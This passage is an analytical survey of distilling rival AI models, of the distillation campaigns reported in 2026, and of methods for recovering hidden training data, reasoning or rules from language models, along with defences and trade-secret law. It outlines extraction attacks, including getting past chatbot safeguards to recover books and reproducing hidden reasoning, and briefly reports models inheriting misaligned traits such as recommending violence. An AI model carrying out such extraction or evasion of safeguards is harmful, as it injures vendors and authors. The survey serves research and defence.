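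DeepSeek was copying its own model, but Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, did something closer to what a rival would do and collected 1,000 worked solutions from Google's Gemini. Training on them took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The resulting model solved 17 of the 30 AIME problems when the researchers made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. That was one fewer than the Gemini model that had supplied the solutions.

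These studies measured task accuracy, not fidelity, so they don't show how well a copy like this would predict Gemini's response to a borderline request.

### When answers carry hidden traits

A teacher model's outputs can also transmit traits that nobody can see in them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any list that broke the format, then trained a second model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose the owl over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. Similarly, students trained only on numbers from a teacher that had been trained to behave badly sometimes recommended violence or crime.

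The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same model, or from models with nearly the same starting weights. To see why, suppose a model has two weights and outputs the weighted sum of its two inputs. Teacher and student both start with both weights at 2. The teacher then acquires a trait, which raises its first weight to 3. The trait shows on the input (1, 0), where the teacher now outputs 3 and the student outputs 2.

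The student trains only on (1, 1), where the teacher outputs 5 and the student outputs 4. To reduce the error, training raises both of the student's weights slightly, say to 2.1. The student now outputs 2.1 on (1, 0), an input it was not trained on, so it has moved towards the trait.

Another student starts with weights of 4 and 0. It also outputs 4 on (1, 1), and the same nudge takes its weights to 4.1 and 0.1. Its output on (1, 0) rises from 4 to 4.1, further from the teacher's 3, so the nudge has moved this student away from the trait. Cloud and colleagues generalize the first case. They prove that if the student and teacher share their starting weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't take the student further from the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

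A rival that distils Claude or GPT normally starts from a different model, so its copy shouldn't inherit hidden traits this way. The copy can still learn anything visible in the text, such as a habit of flattering the user. The risk is greater for a vendor that builds its product on a model anyone can download, because a copier could start from the same weights, and the copy might then pick up traits from the vendor's private training that aren't apparent in the answers.

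### The campaigns reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using Claude to train their own models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | What the queries were mostly about |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, rewording politically sensitive questions |
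| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It alleges that the companies went through resellers who spread requests over many accounts, so that banning one account made little difference. The individual prompts often looked harmless, but Anthropic says it recognized the copying from tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

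Other American companies made similar complaints that month. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests aimed at Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. In April the White House made a similar accusation in a memo summarised by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

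In July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, President Trump's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Chow reported the accusation in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026).

On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies Anthropic had named had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

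On September 30, OpenAI published a report of a much smaller campaign against its own models. The operators wanted the reasoning that the models produce before they answer, which OpenAI keeps hidden. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, they got the models to reproduce this reasoning as visible text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and 15,000 suspicious users by July 28, when OpenAI shut the operation down. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot and wasn't sure whether the rest was connected.

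### The replies and the evidence

The Chinese government rejected the September advisory the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to its own technological strength, and the ministry urged the United States to stop making unfounded accusations, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation ahead* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the reporters. The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, as Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) for the state-run Global Times. In July, Beijing had made a counter-accusation that American AI firms trained models on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's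 *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, had answered the July accusation sarcastically, writing that Fable 5 came out on July 1 and Kimi K3 on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his post and outside experts who complained that US officials had offered no evidence.

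Xian's argument is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic announced Fable 5 for general use on June 9, which would make the gap five weeks. That is too short to build Kimi K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs, but they could still have been used in the last stages of training. The instruction and reasoning stages of Olmo 3 took nine days, and training *s1* took 26 minutes.

Some of the advisory's dates are also impossible. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek kept updating its models through 2025, so the agencies may have given the wrong end date, but the error makes the rest of the list harder to trust.

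Whether distillation is the core of Chinese development, as the agencies describe it, depends on what "core" means. Olmo 3 was trained on trillions of tokens of text, while the agencies allege that billions of tokens of answers were extracted, perhaps a thousandth as much. That can't have replaced the basic training, but it could still account for much of the skill that customers notice, given how much 1,000 examples improved the model in *s1*.

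Of the three accounts, Anthropic's describes the most evidence. The company matched network addresses, payment methods and request data, traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Some other companies had seen the same activity on their own systems. Anthropic published none of the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Its count of suspicious exchanges is probably accurate, since it can see its own traffic. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot and told Johnson that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

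Even a correct count of exchanges doesn't measure how much training data a company obtained. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 accounts and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* describes a further allegation Anthropic made in September, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' prompts to Claude and presented the replies as their own. A company that did this would be reselling Claude, whether or not it also kept the replies for training.

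The campaign against OpenAI began at a low level on July 1 and peaked ten days after Kimi K3 came out. If Moonshot was behind it, most of what it collected would have been useful only for a later model.

### Defences and what they cost

OpenAI has since concentrated on protecting the hidden reasoning. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes a combination of model changes, monitoring and account bans. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, the 16,000 prompts of late July would have produced 8,640 successes against the older model and 32 against the newer one.

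OpenAI also tested whether the exact reasoning is worth protecting. It trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from the exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries. Students can still learn something from a summary, or from the final answer, which no vendor can hide.

Hiding the reasoning has a drawback for honest customers. O'Shei argues that people who run AI agents need to see it because it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. If the customer can't read it, the agent may do damage before anyone notices.

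NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that a company subtly alter its model's answers when it suspects distillation. Savani, Trockman and colleagues developed a version of this in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). Their method changes how a model chooses its words so that its reasoning remains usable but a student model trained on it learns poorly. The original model also made more mistakes as they applied the method more strongly. A vendor could apply it only to suspicious accounts, but a legitimate customer who sends many similar queries might get worse answers without learning why.

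A vendor can also mark its answers and look for the mark in a rival's model. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) slightly biased a model's choice of words according to a secret pattern. A second model trained on the text picked up the bias, which the researchers could detect with great confidence even when only 5% of the training text carried the mark. This would be much better evidence than network addresses, because it comes from the finished model, while addresses only help show who sent the queries. However, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that a copier can remove the inherited mark and keep the skills, so a watermark would mostly catch copiers who didn't expect one.

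Detection from traffic patterns works better against large campaigns than small ones. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges were easy to notice, but requests for the 1,000 solutions used to train *s1* would look like a software company's normal use in one afternoon.

### Outputs compared with published rules

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are free to download. If the allegations are broadly right, several companies that could read both documents still spent money and effort to obtain millions of answers, because they wanted abilities in coding, tool use and reasoning, which the documents barely cover. A constitution can include an instruction to be careful with a user's files, but a model can't learn to find bugs by studying it.

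The grading tasks that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek come closest in these campaigns to a direct comparison. DeepSeek already had a labelling rule, the rubric, but allegedly wanted Claude's verdicts on which answers satisfied it so that it could reward its own model. This fits the codebook experiments, in which the written rule left much to the judgement of whoever applied it.

MiniMax's behaviour supports the same conclusion. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of the alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A new set of rules is unlikely to have prompted such a quick switch.

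But the accused companies were building general-purpose chatbots, and rules determine very little of how a chatbot behaves. The campaigns are not evidence about a narrow filter with published keyword patterns, which a copier could simply run. They are also not evidence of how much the answers improved anyone's model. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the answers, which only the accused companies could do.

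The two kinds of copying also leave different traces. Anthropic can count suspicious queries, but it cannot tell who has used its constitution to train a model. A rival could have relied heavily on the document, or used it to choose questions for Claude, and Anthropic's account of the copying would be the same.

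## Recovering the withheld rules or data from a model

A company that publishes its labelling rules but keeps its training data secret, or does the reverse, is relying on nobody being able to recover the hidden part from the trained model. People can copy a model's behaviour from its answers without obtaining the rules or the data, but a rival who recovered the hidden part could study it, improve on it and use it to train other models.

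Ateniese, Felici and colleagues argued in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013) that a classifier's advantage over its competitors may well come from its training set. Makers of speech-recognition software, for example, relied on the same well-known methods, and Nuance described its own in patents and on its website. If one product recognized speech more accurately than another, better training recordings were a likely reason. The researchers tested whether someone who had the trained classifier could find out what kind of data it was trained on.

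### Training a classifier on other classifiers

Their method treats whole classifiers as examples to learn from.

1. The attacker picks a yes-or-no property that the secret data might have, such as "all the speakers have Indian accents".
2. They put together many training sets of their own, some with the property and some without.
3. They train a classifier on each set, using the same algorithm as the target.
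4. They write out the internal numbers of each classifier and label them according to whether its training set had the property.
5. They train a second classifier on these labelled numbers and apply it to the numbers inside the target.

For the speech test, Ateniese and colleagues used 11,137 recordings from the public collection VoxForge. A speech recogniser of this type stores a list of averages and variances for each speech sound, and the second classifier judged one sound at a time. It identified the accent correctly in 922 of 1,016 cases (91%). With only the five sounds that differed most between accents, it was correct in 306 of 314 (97%). The recognisers had picked up information about accents while being trained to recognise words, although nobody had given them any.

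The method also worked on a program that sorts internet traffic. The second classifier determined with 96% accuracy whether the training data had included visits to Google's search engine. This leak is less surprising because the traffic program was a support vector machine, which keeps some of its training examples in the finished model.

These cases were easy because the training sets either consisted entirely of Indian speakers or contained none. A competitor would more likely want to know whether the share was 10% or 20%. The attacker also has to think of the property in advance and needs the classifier's internal numbers, which a customer can extract from installed software but not from an online service. Ateniese and colleagues had no legal permission to test the attack on a commercial product.

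Later attacks work without access to the model's internal numbers. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) describes an attack on fine-tuned language models, which have been trained further on a specialised dataset. The attacker has the model generate many texts and counts how many have a given property, assuming that the proportion in the output reflects the proportion in the dataset. With a medical chatbot, this might reveal the proportion of female patients. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) argues that further training can block such attacks.

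### Repeating the training text

A language model has memorised a training text if it gives that text an unusually high probability because the text was in its training data. Membership inference only tests texts that the attacker already has, so to rebuild a secret dataset, the attacker would need to get the model to output texts they don't have.

Counting how often a model reproduces its training data overstates memorisation, because a good model can sometimes predict how a sentence ends without having memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by also testing similar texts that were not in the model's training data. They prompted OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, with 50 tokens from a Wikipedia article and checked whether it continued with the article's exact words.

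| Length of the continuation | Articles in the training data | Articles from after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Guessing explains about a quarter of the apparent memorisation of short passages, since the model would reproduce that share even if it had never seen the text. Guessing explains very little of the apparent memorisation of long passages, but the model reproduced fewer than one in a hundred of them.

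*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Repetition explains much of why some texts are memorised and others are not. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), the open model Comma correctly continued passages that occurred once in its training data 0.9% of the time, and passages that occurred at least ten times 48.5% of the time. Only 26 passages occurred that often, and for OLMo 3 the rise was much smaller, from 0.2% to 2.8%. According to *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), larger models also memorise more, and people recover more when they supply a longer stretch of the original.

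Models can memorise large parts of popular books, which appear in many places online. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books in its training data. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in a book by the same author that was too new for the model to have seen. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

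Most of that text would never appear in practice. The threshold for one book was a probability of about one in 10²¹, so someone making a thousand attempts per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be reasonably sure of seeing a passage that unlikely. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, Cooper and colleagues estimate that 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is recoverable word for word, or 18.7% if small errors are allowed. Both estimates are for someone who already has the 50 tokens before each passage.

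In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried commercial chatbots, which have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. They supplied only the opening words of a book and had the model continue. These are the results of their best runs on the first Harry Potter book, from August and September 2025:

| Model | Share of the book recovered nearly word for word | Did they have to get round the safeguards? |
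|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorised, but most of their experiments on 11 copyrighted books still recovered no more than 10% of the text.

These results matter more to authors than to competitors, who can simply buy Harry Potter. By contrast, most documents in a company's private archive probably occur only once or twice in the training data. The evidence about repetition suggests that an outsider would recover little of the archive word for word and would have trouble telling real passages from plausible ones the model made up.

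### Recovering the examples that shape behaviour

A rival may most want the much smaller collections of data that developers use in post-training, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) had OLMo 2 13B generate a million examples, then searched the 939,000 real examples from one stage of its post-training for the closest match to each.

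Comparing the texts by meaning produced at least ten times as many matches as comparing them letter by letter, which produced almost none. One generated maths question had the same numbers and correct answer as a real one, but different wrong options. The two questions were 70% similar by letters and 99% similar by meaning.

A close match in meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than a long identical passage. Many school maths questions resemble one another, so a model that had learned to write them would sometimes come close to a real one by chance. Comparing the generated examples with similar questions the model had never seen, as Cooper and colleagues did with Wikipedia, would show how often such chance matches occur.

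It hardly matters to a rival whether a model memorised an example or invented it, as long as the example works for training. Barbero and colleagues trained a smaller version of OLMo 2 on about 930,000 generated examples, after some filtering, and compared it with a version trained on the real ones.

| Test | Trained on real examples | Trained on generated examples |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
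| School maths (GSM8K) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 59.5 | 59.2 |
| Following precise instructions (IFE) | 66.2 | 50.3 |

The generated examples worked well as a replacement on most tests, but poorly on those that required following precise instructions. Barbero and colleagues suspect that too few of the examples covered that skill.

The researchers also studied reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. A model trained this way reproduced some of its practice questions word for word, which surprised them because the rewards don't directly encourage a model to repeat the questions. A fresh model trained on 57,000 questions and answers generated in this way did about as well on four maths tests as the model that had practised on the real ones.

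All these experiments used models that anyone can download. The technique depends on controlling the exact format of the model's input, which a commercial service normally doesn't allow. Barbero and colleagues don't rule out a version that works on closed models, but they didn't test one.

### Choosing substitute data from the weights

Some companies publish a model's weights both before and after fine-tuning but keep the fine-tuning data secret. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), Morris, Yin and colleagues used the difference between the two sets of weights to pick public texts that would change the model in a similar way.

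Suppose a model has two weights, and fine-tuning raised the first by 2 and the second by 1. Training on text A would raise only the first weight, by 1, and training on text B would raise both by 1. Together, A and B produce exactly the observed change, so they are a good substitute for the secret data. Two texts like B would raise both weights by 2, a change in the wrong direction. The method therefore chooses texts for their combined effect. When Morris and colleagues instead took the texts that scored best individually, they got many similar ones, and the resulting model was worse than one trained on a random selection.

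In the main test, they chose 1,000 passages from 10,000 on Wikipedia and had the fine-tuned model label them. They then trained the original model on those passages and measured its accuracy:

| Task | Random passages | Chosen passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 topics | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55% | 64% | 81% |

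The real training sets had 10,000 examples, so their size may explain part of the remaining gap. The chosen passages were a useful substitute on the news task, but by a measure of similarity in meaning they were hardly any closer to the secret data than random passages were. The theorem on deniable training data shows that different datasets can lead to the same weights, so a method like this can't generally prove which one the company used. The method did better when Morris and colleagues mixed some of the real data into the pool, so it might help someone who suspects that the data are already online.

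### Inferring rules from choices

Rules are much shorter than datasets, and an outsider can try to infer them from the decisions they produced. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for deriving a short list of principles from preference data, which are pairs of replies with a record of which one a rater chose.

1. A language model looks at the pairs and suggests principles that could explain each choice, such as "prefer the reply that gives a source".
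2. The software groups suggestions that mean roughly the same thing and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records which reply it favours, or that it doesn't apply.
4. The software counts how often each principle agrees with the rater, discards those that are often wrong or rarely relevant, and keeps the best few.

The researchers tested the list of principles by giving it to a language model and having the model predict the raters' choices. The principles helped little on ordinary human preferences, because the model's own judgement already matched most of the choices. They helped much more when the researchers reversed all the choices, raising the model's accuracy from below chance to clearly above it. The method is therefore most informative about a vendor whose rules differ from what a model would already assume.

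A list of principles that predicts the raters' choices may not be the list they used. Suppose a vendor tells its raters to prefer replies that give a source, and in 90% of the pairs the reply with a source is also the longer one. The principle "prefer the longer reply" would then predict 90% of the choices, but a copy trained on it would learn to pad its answers. Findeis and colleagues warn that different sets of principles can fit the same data about equally well.

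An outsider also needs the raters' choices between pairs of replies. If the vendor keeps these secret, the outsider can have the deployed model choose instead, though its choices may differ from the raters'.

### The document recovered from Claude

In late November 2025, Richard Weiss published a document of about 14,000 tokens (roughly 10,000 words) that he had reconstructed from Claude Opus 4.5. It described the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude to have. Weiss had noticed the model producing what looked like part of an internal document, so he collected many outputs and kept the wording they had in common.

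Companies often give a chatbot hidden instructions at the start of each conversation. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways of stealing them. The model had instead learned Weiss's document in training. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed in early December that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it. She said such reconstructions weren't always accurate but most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document".

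Askell's statement is the main evidence that Weiss's reconstruction was accurate, but she gave no error rate. Agreement between the model's outputs couldn't have established accuracy, since a model can make the same mistake every time. Anthropic was still revising the document and later published a new version, so comparing that version with Weiss's text would mix up his errors with Anthropic's changes.

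Models generally reproduce little of their training data, but a document that a company wants a model to absorb is an exception. The company has good reason to train on it repeatedly, and repetition makes a text easier to recover. A guideline that only human raters see is safer from this kind of recovery because it never enters the training data, though an outsider could still try to infer it from the raters' choices.

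### The original or a working substitute

Weiss recovered something close to the original text, while Findeis and colleagues looked for principles that predict the same choices. Researchers have taken both approaches with training data. Ahmed and colleagues recovered the text of a book, and Morris and colleagues found other texts that train a similar model.

Someone who wants to copy a model needs only a substitute that works. For example, a company building a rival filter for job advertisements gains nothing from knowing the exact wording of the vendor's rule if another rule gives the same labels. Someone who wants to evade the filter also needs the substitute to match it on borderline cases, which is harder to achieve.

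Exact recovery is a particular risk for the holder of a trade secret, because publishing the original text permanently ends its secrecy. Recovering a substitute leaves the original secret, though the original may be worth much less if competitors no longer need it. Property inference can also harm the holder without recovering a single example. If a speech company's advantage came from recording many people with strong accents, a competitor who learned this could make similar recordings.

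### Defences and their costs

The most effective defence against several of these methods is to keep the weights on the company's own computers. Ateniese and colleagues' original attack and the method of Morris and colleagues both need the weights, and Barbero and colleagues needed control over the input format. However, customers then can't run the model on their own machines and have to send their data to the company.

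Returning less detail with each answer makes a model harder to copy and can also help protect its training data. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) reports that the services for GPT-4 and Gemini could return the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, Microsoft's Azure service returned five, and those for GPT-5 and Claude returned none. Customers who don't get probabilities lose a convenient way of checking how sure the model is. The protection is also limited, as Ahmed and colleagues recovered whole books from output text alone.

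Liu and colleagues tested combinations of defences on Llama 3.1 8B, using passages from books. They assumed an idealised attacker who already knows the text and always picks the best settings, and estimated the share of passages that would take fewer than about four billion attempts to extract. That share was 20% for the original model, 0.4% after instruction training and extra training against word-for-word repetition, and 0.03% when limits on output detail were added. They didn't report how much these measures reduced the model's usefulness. Training a model not to repeat passages exactly may also do little against a team like Barbero's, which only needs examples with the same meaning.

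Removing duplicates from the training data takes fewer resources and reduces the repetition that leads to memorisation. Liu and colleagues caution that it can also make some texts easier to extract. Removing everything similar to a text makes it more unusual, and unusual texts were among the easiest to extract in their tests.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. The developer adds random noise during training so that including or leaving out any one example can change the probability of any result only slightly. A number ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection. In the simplest case, if an attacker had a chance p₀ of producing a secret text without the model, the guarantee caps their chance with the model at

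e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀).

With ε = 1, differential privacy lets an attacker's chance of guessing a text rise from one in a million to at most about 2.7 in a million, which protects a random password very well. But a chance of 50% can rise to 73%. Because the guarantee limits only how much the model adds to the attacker's chance, it gives little protection to a text that is already easy to predict, such as a standard form letter or a famous passage. Liu and colleagues prove that neither differential privacy nor resistance to membership inference guarantees that a text is hard to extract. In their experiments, adding noise reduced extraction, but making the guarantee stricter reduced it only slightly more.

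The guarantee also covers one example at a time, so it doesn't hide a property of the whole dataset. Ateniese and colleagues repeated their network-traffic test on a simple model trained with this kind of noise, and could still easily tell whether the data had included visits to Google. For the same reason, a document that appears in thousands of training examples gets little protection.

The noise makes models noticeably worse. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights trained from scratch with differential privacy, and said that models trained this way were about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. A vendor might accept that loss to protect medical records, but a company using differential privacy mainly to protect its lead over competitors would give up most of that lead.

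These defences do little to hide a labelling rule. The rule affects thousands of labels, and training is meant to make the model follow it. If the model does so reliably, anyone who can test it on enough cases can work out roughly what the rule is. A vendor could make the rule harder to infer by making some answers inconsistent, but its customers would get those answers too.

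## What companies publish, what they withhold and what the law protects

A company gives up little secrecy by publishing a labelling rule, since outsiders can often infer the rule from the model's answers. OpenAI has published its Model Spec under CC0 since February 2025, and Anthropic released Claude's current constitution under it in January 2026. CC0 waives copyright and lets anyone use a text for any purpose without permission, so a rival may copy either document word for word and train its own chatbot on it.

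Neither company releases the conversations, ratings or weights behind its main products. The table compares the two companies with Meta, which publishes the rules its moderators apply on Facebook and Instagram, and with X, which has released much of the code that picks posts for users' feeds.

| | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Meta (content moderation) | X (feed recommendations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
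| Rules | Public constitution | Public Model Spec | Public Community Standards | Public scoring formula |
| Inputs | Described in general terms | Described in general terms | Secret | Secret |
| Labels | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| Training or ranking code | Secret | Secret | Secret | Largely public |
| Weights | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| Licence for the public part | CC0 | CC0 | No open licence | AGPL 3.0 (2023 release), Apache 2.0 (2026 release) |
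| Reason for withholding the rest | Competition (inferred) | Competition and safety (stated) | Privacy and competition (both inferred) | Privacy and safety (stated), competition (inferred) |

The companies give similar reasons for publishing. Anthropic says its constitution lets readers tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended and which are mistakes. OpenAI wanted a public discussion of how models should behave. When Meta first published its moderators' detailed guidelines in 2018, it said people would see what it allows and what it doesn't, and experts could suggest improvements.

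Companies say less about why they withhold information than about what they publish. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for not describing how it built the dataset. The same year Twitter, now X, said it was withholding training data and weights to protect users' safety and privacy. That is plausible, since the data record what people read and liked, but withholding the data and weights also stops a rival from running the same system.

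X's code shows how little a public formula can reveal. In the 2023 release, a post's score was a sum of predicted probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed number, which was 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. If the system predicted a 20% chance that you would like a post and a 1% chance that you would reply, those two terms came to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.235. For a post with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, they came to 0.43, so it would rank higher if the other terms were equal. The sum is simple, but the probabilities came from a neural network with about 48 million weights, trained on how users had reacted to earlier posts. Those likes and replies were the training labels, so a rival with all of X's code would still need a large social network to collect them.

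### Training data as source code

X's choice fits advice that the engineer Pete Warden published in 2022. In *How Should you Protect your Machine Learning Models and IP?*, he tells companies to treat training data like source code, the text that programmers write, and model files like compiled programs, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read or change. Warden had spent a decade helping teams inside and outside Google launch machine-learning products, most of which ran on phones and other devices, where the customer holds the model file.

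Warden says he could copy most products faster with only the dataset than with only the training and deployment code. The data contain the product's detailed requirements, which engineers refine as they learn what it needs. A model file contains only the result, and he compares using it to turning "a hamburger back into a cow". A competitor with different hardware or customers would have to change the model, and Warden thinks the competitor would do better to start from a public one.

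The experiments mostly support Warden on the value of data. The LIMO researchers needed only 817 worked solutions to make a strong public model much better at competition maths. But some parts of a dataset are easier to replace than others. Jagielski and colleagues matched 96% of a classifier's answers using all its training images but only 250 labels. Marin's developers had trouble training a large model even though they had the data, so the know-how in the code and notes is worth more than Warden suggests.

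His hamburger comparison has held up less well. Morris and colleagues used published weights to choose substitute training data, and Barbero and colleagues had a model generate training examples that worked nearly as well as the real ones on most tests. Someone with the weights file can also have the model label any number of new inputs, without paying for queries or being noticed, and train a model of their own design on the answers. They then don't need to modify the original file, which is hard to change.

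Warden expects copies made through an online service to lose quality too. DeepSeek's larger student model scored about seven points lower than its teacher in competition maths, but many customers would accept a loss of that size for a lower price.

He also suggests planting an odd answer in the training data as a trap. For example, a company could train an image model to call every Starbucks logo a duck. If a rival's product did the same, it would almost certainly derive from the original, even if the rival had slightly altered the weights. The trap is better at detecting a stolen file than a distilled copy, which would probably learn the odd answer only if some of the copier's queries contained the logo.

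Warden doesn't discuss labelling rules, but the same reasoning implies that a company should guard executable rules as closely as its data. The rules that Meisenbacher and Norlander wrote, for example, are literally source code. A written guideline is more like a description of what a program should do, which is useful to a competitor but can't be run.

He calls copying a model file a clear copyright violation, while stressing that he isn't a lawyer. The law is less clear, because an automatic process produces the weights and American copyright requires a human author. In *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025) expect neither patents nor copyright to protect an algorithm such as one that matches songs to listeners' moods, so its developer would have to rely on trade-secret law.

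### What counts as a trade secret

The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most American state laws, protects information only if it has economic value because others don't generally know it and can't readily ascertain it by proper means, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret (quoted in Buccafusco and colleagues). The EU's 2016 directive has a similar test. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) traces the international standard to TRIPS, a 1995 trade agreement whose drafters rejected an American proposal to treat secrets as property and based protection on rules against unfair competition.

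An unpublished dataset can qualify as a trade secret even if it consists of public material, but a published constitution can't. TRIPS protects information that is secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so it may cover a company's secret selection of web pages even if anyone can read the individual pages. Chen (2026), in *The Promise and Perils of Enterprise Data as Trade Secrets*, finds growing recognition of private compilations in the United States, the EU and China.

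A company can meet the requirement of reasonable efforts with ordinary precautions. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, listed its precautions in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Employees sign confidentiality terms and can open only the datasets they need for a project, and only while it lasts. The company also stages mock security breaches.

Trade-secret law protects information from being taken, but not from being discovered independently. Under the US federal statute, reverse engineering and independent derivation are not improper means of getting a secret. The EU directive lets people observe, study, take apart or test a product that is on public sale or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. A competitor may therefore buy a speech recogniser and study what it does.

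Contracts can narrow this freedom. Warden reports that every commercial speech-recognition service he knows of forbids customers to train their own models on its output. In the EU, such a term, if valid, may remove the exemption for testing. In the United States, it at least lets the vendor sue for breach of contract.

Mass querying is harder to classify. In the American case *Compulife v. Newman*, the defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million life-insurance quotes from a website in four days. Any visitor could get a free quote, but the appeals court held in 2020 that collecting so many by machine could be an improper way of acquiring the database behind them. In 2024 it upheld a ruling against the defendants. A vendor could make the same argument about millions of queries to a chatbot.

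Chen argues against extending the law this far. He would protect a compilation with a public front end only if the owner limits access to a small number of users, and he would allow scraping unless the scraper breaks into a system or directly gets round a genuine restriction. Under his test, a paying customer who sends many queries would not be misusing a trade secret. Using the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic alleges might still count as getting round a restriction.

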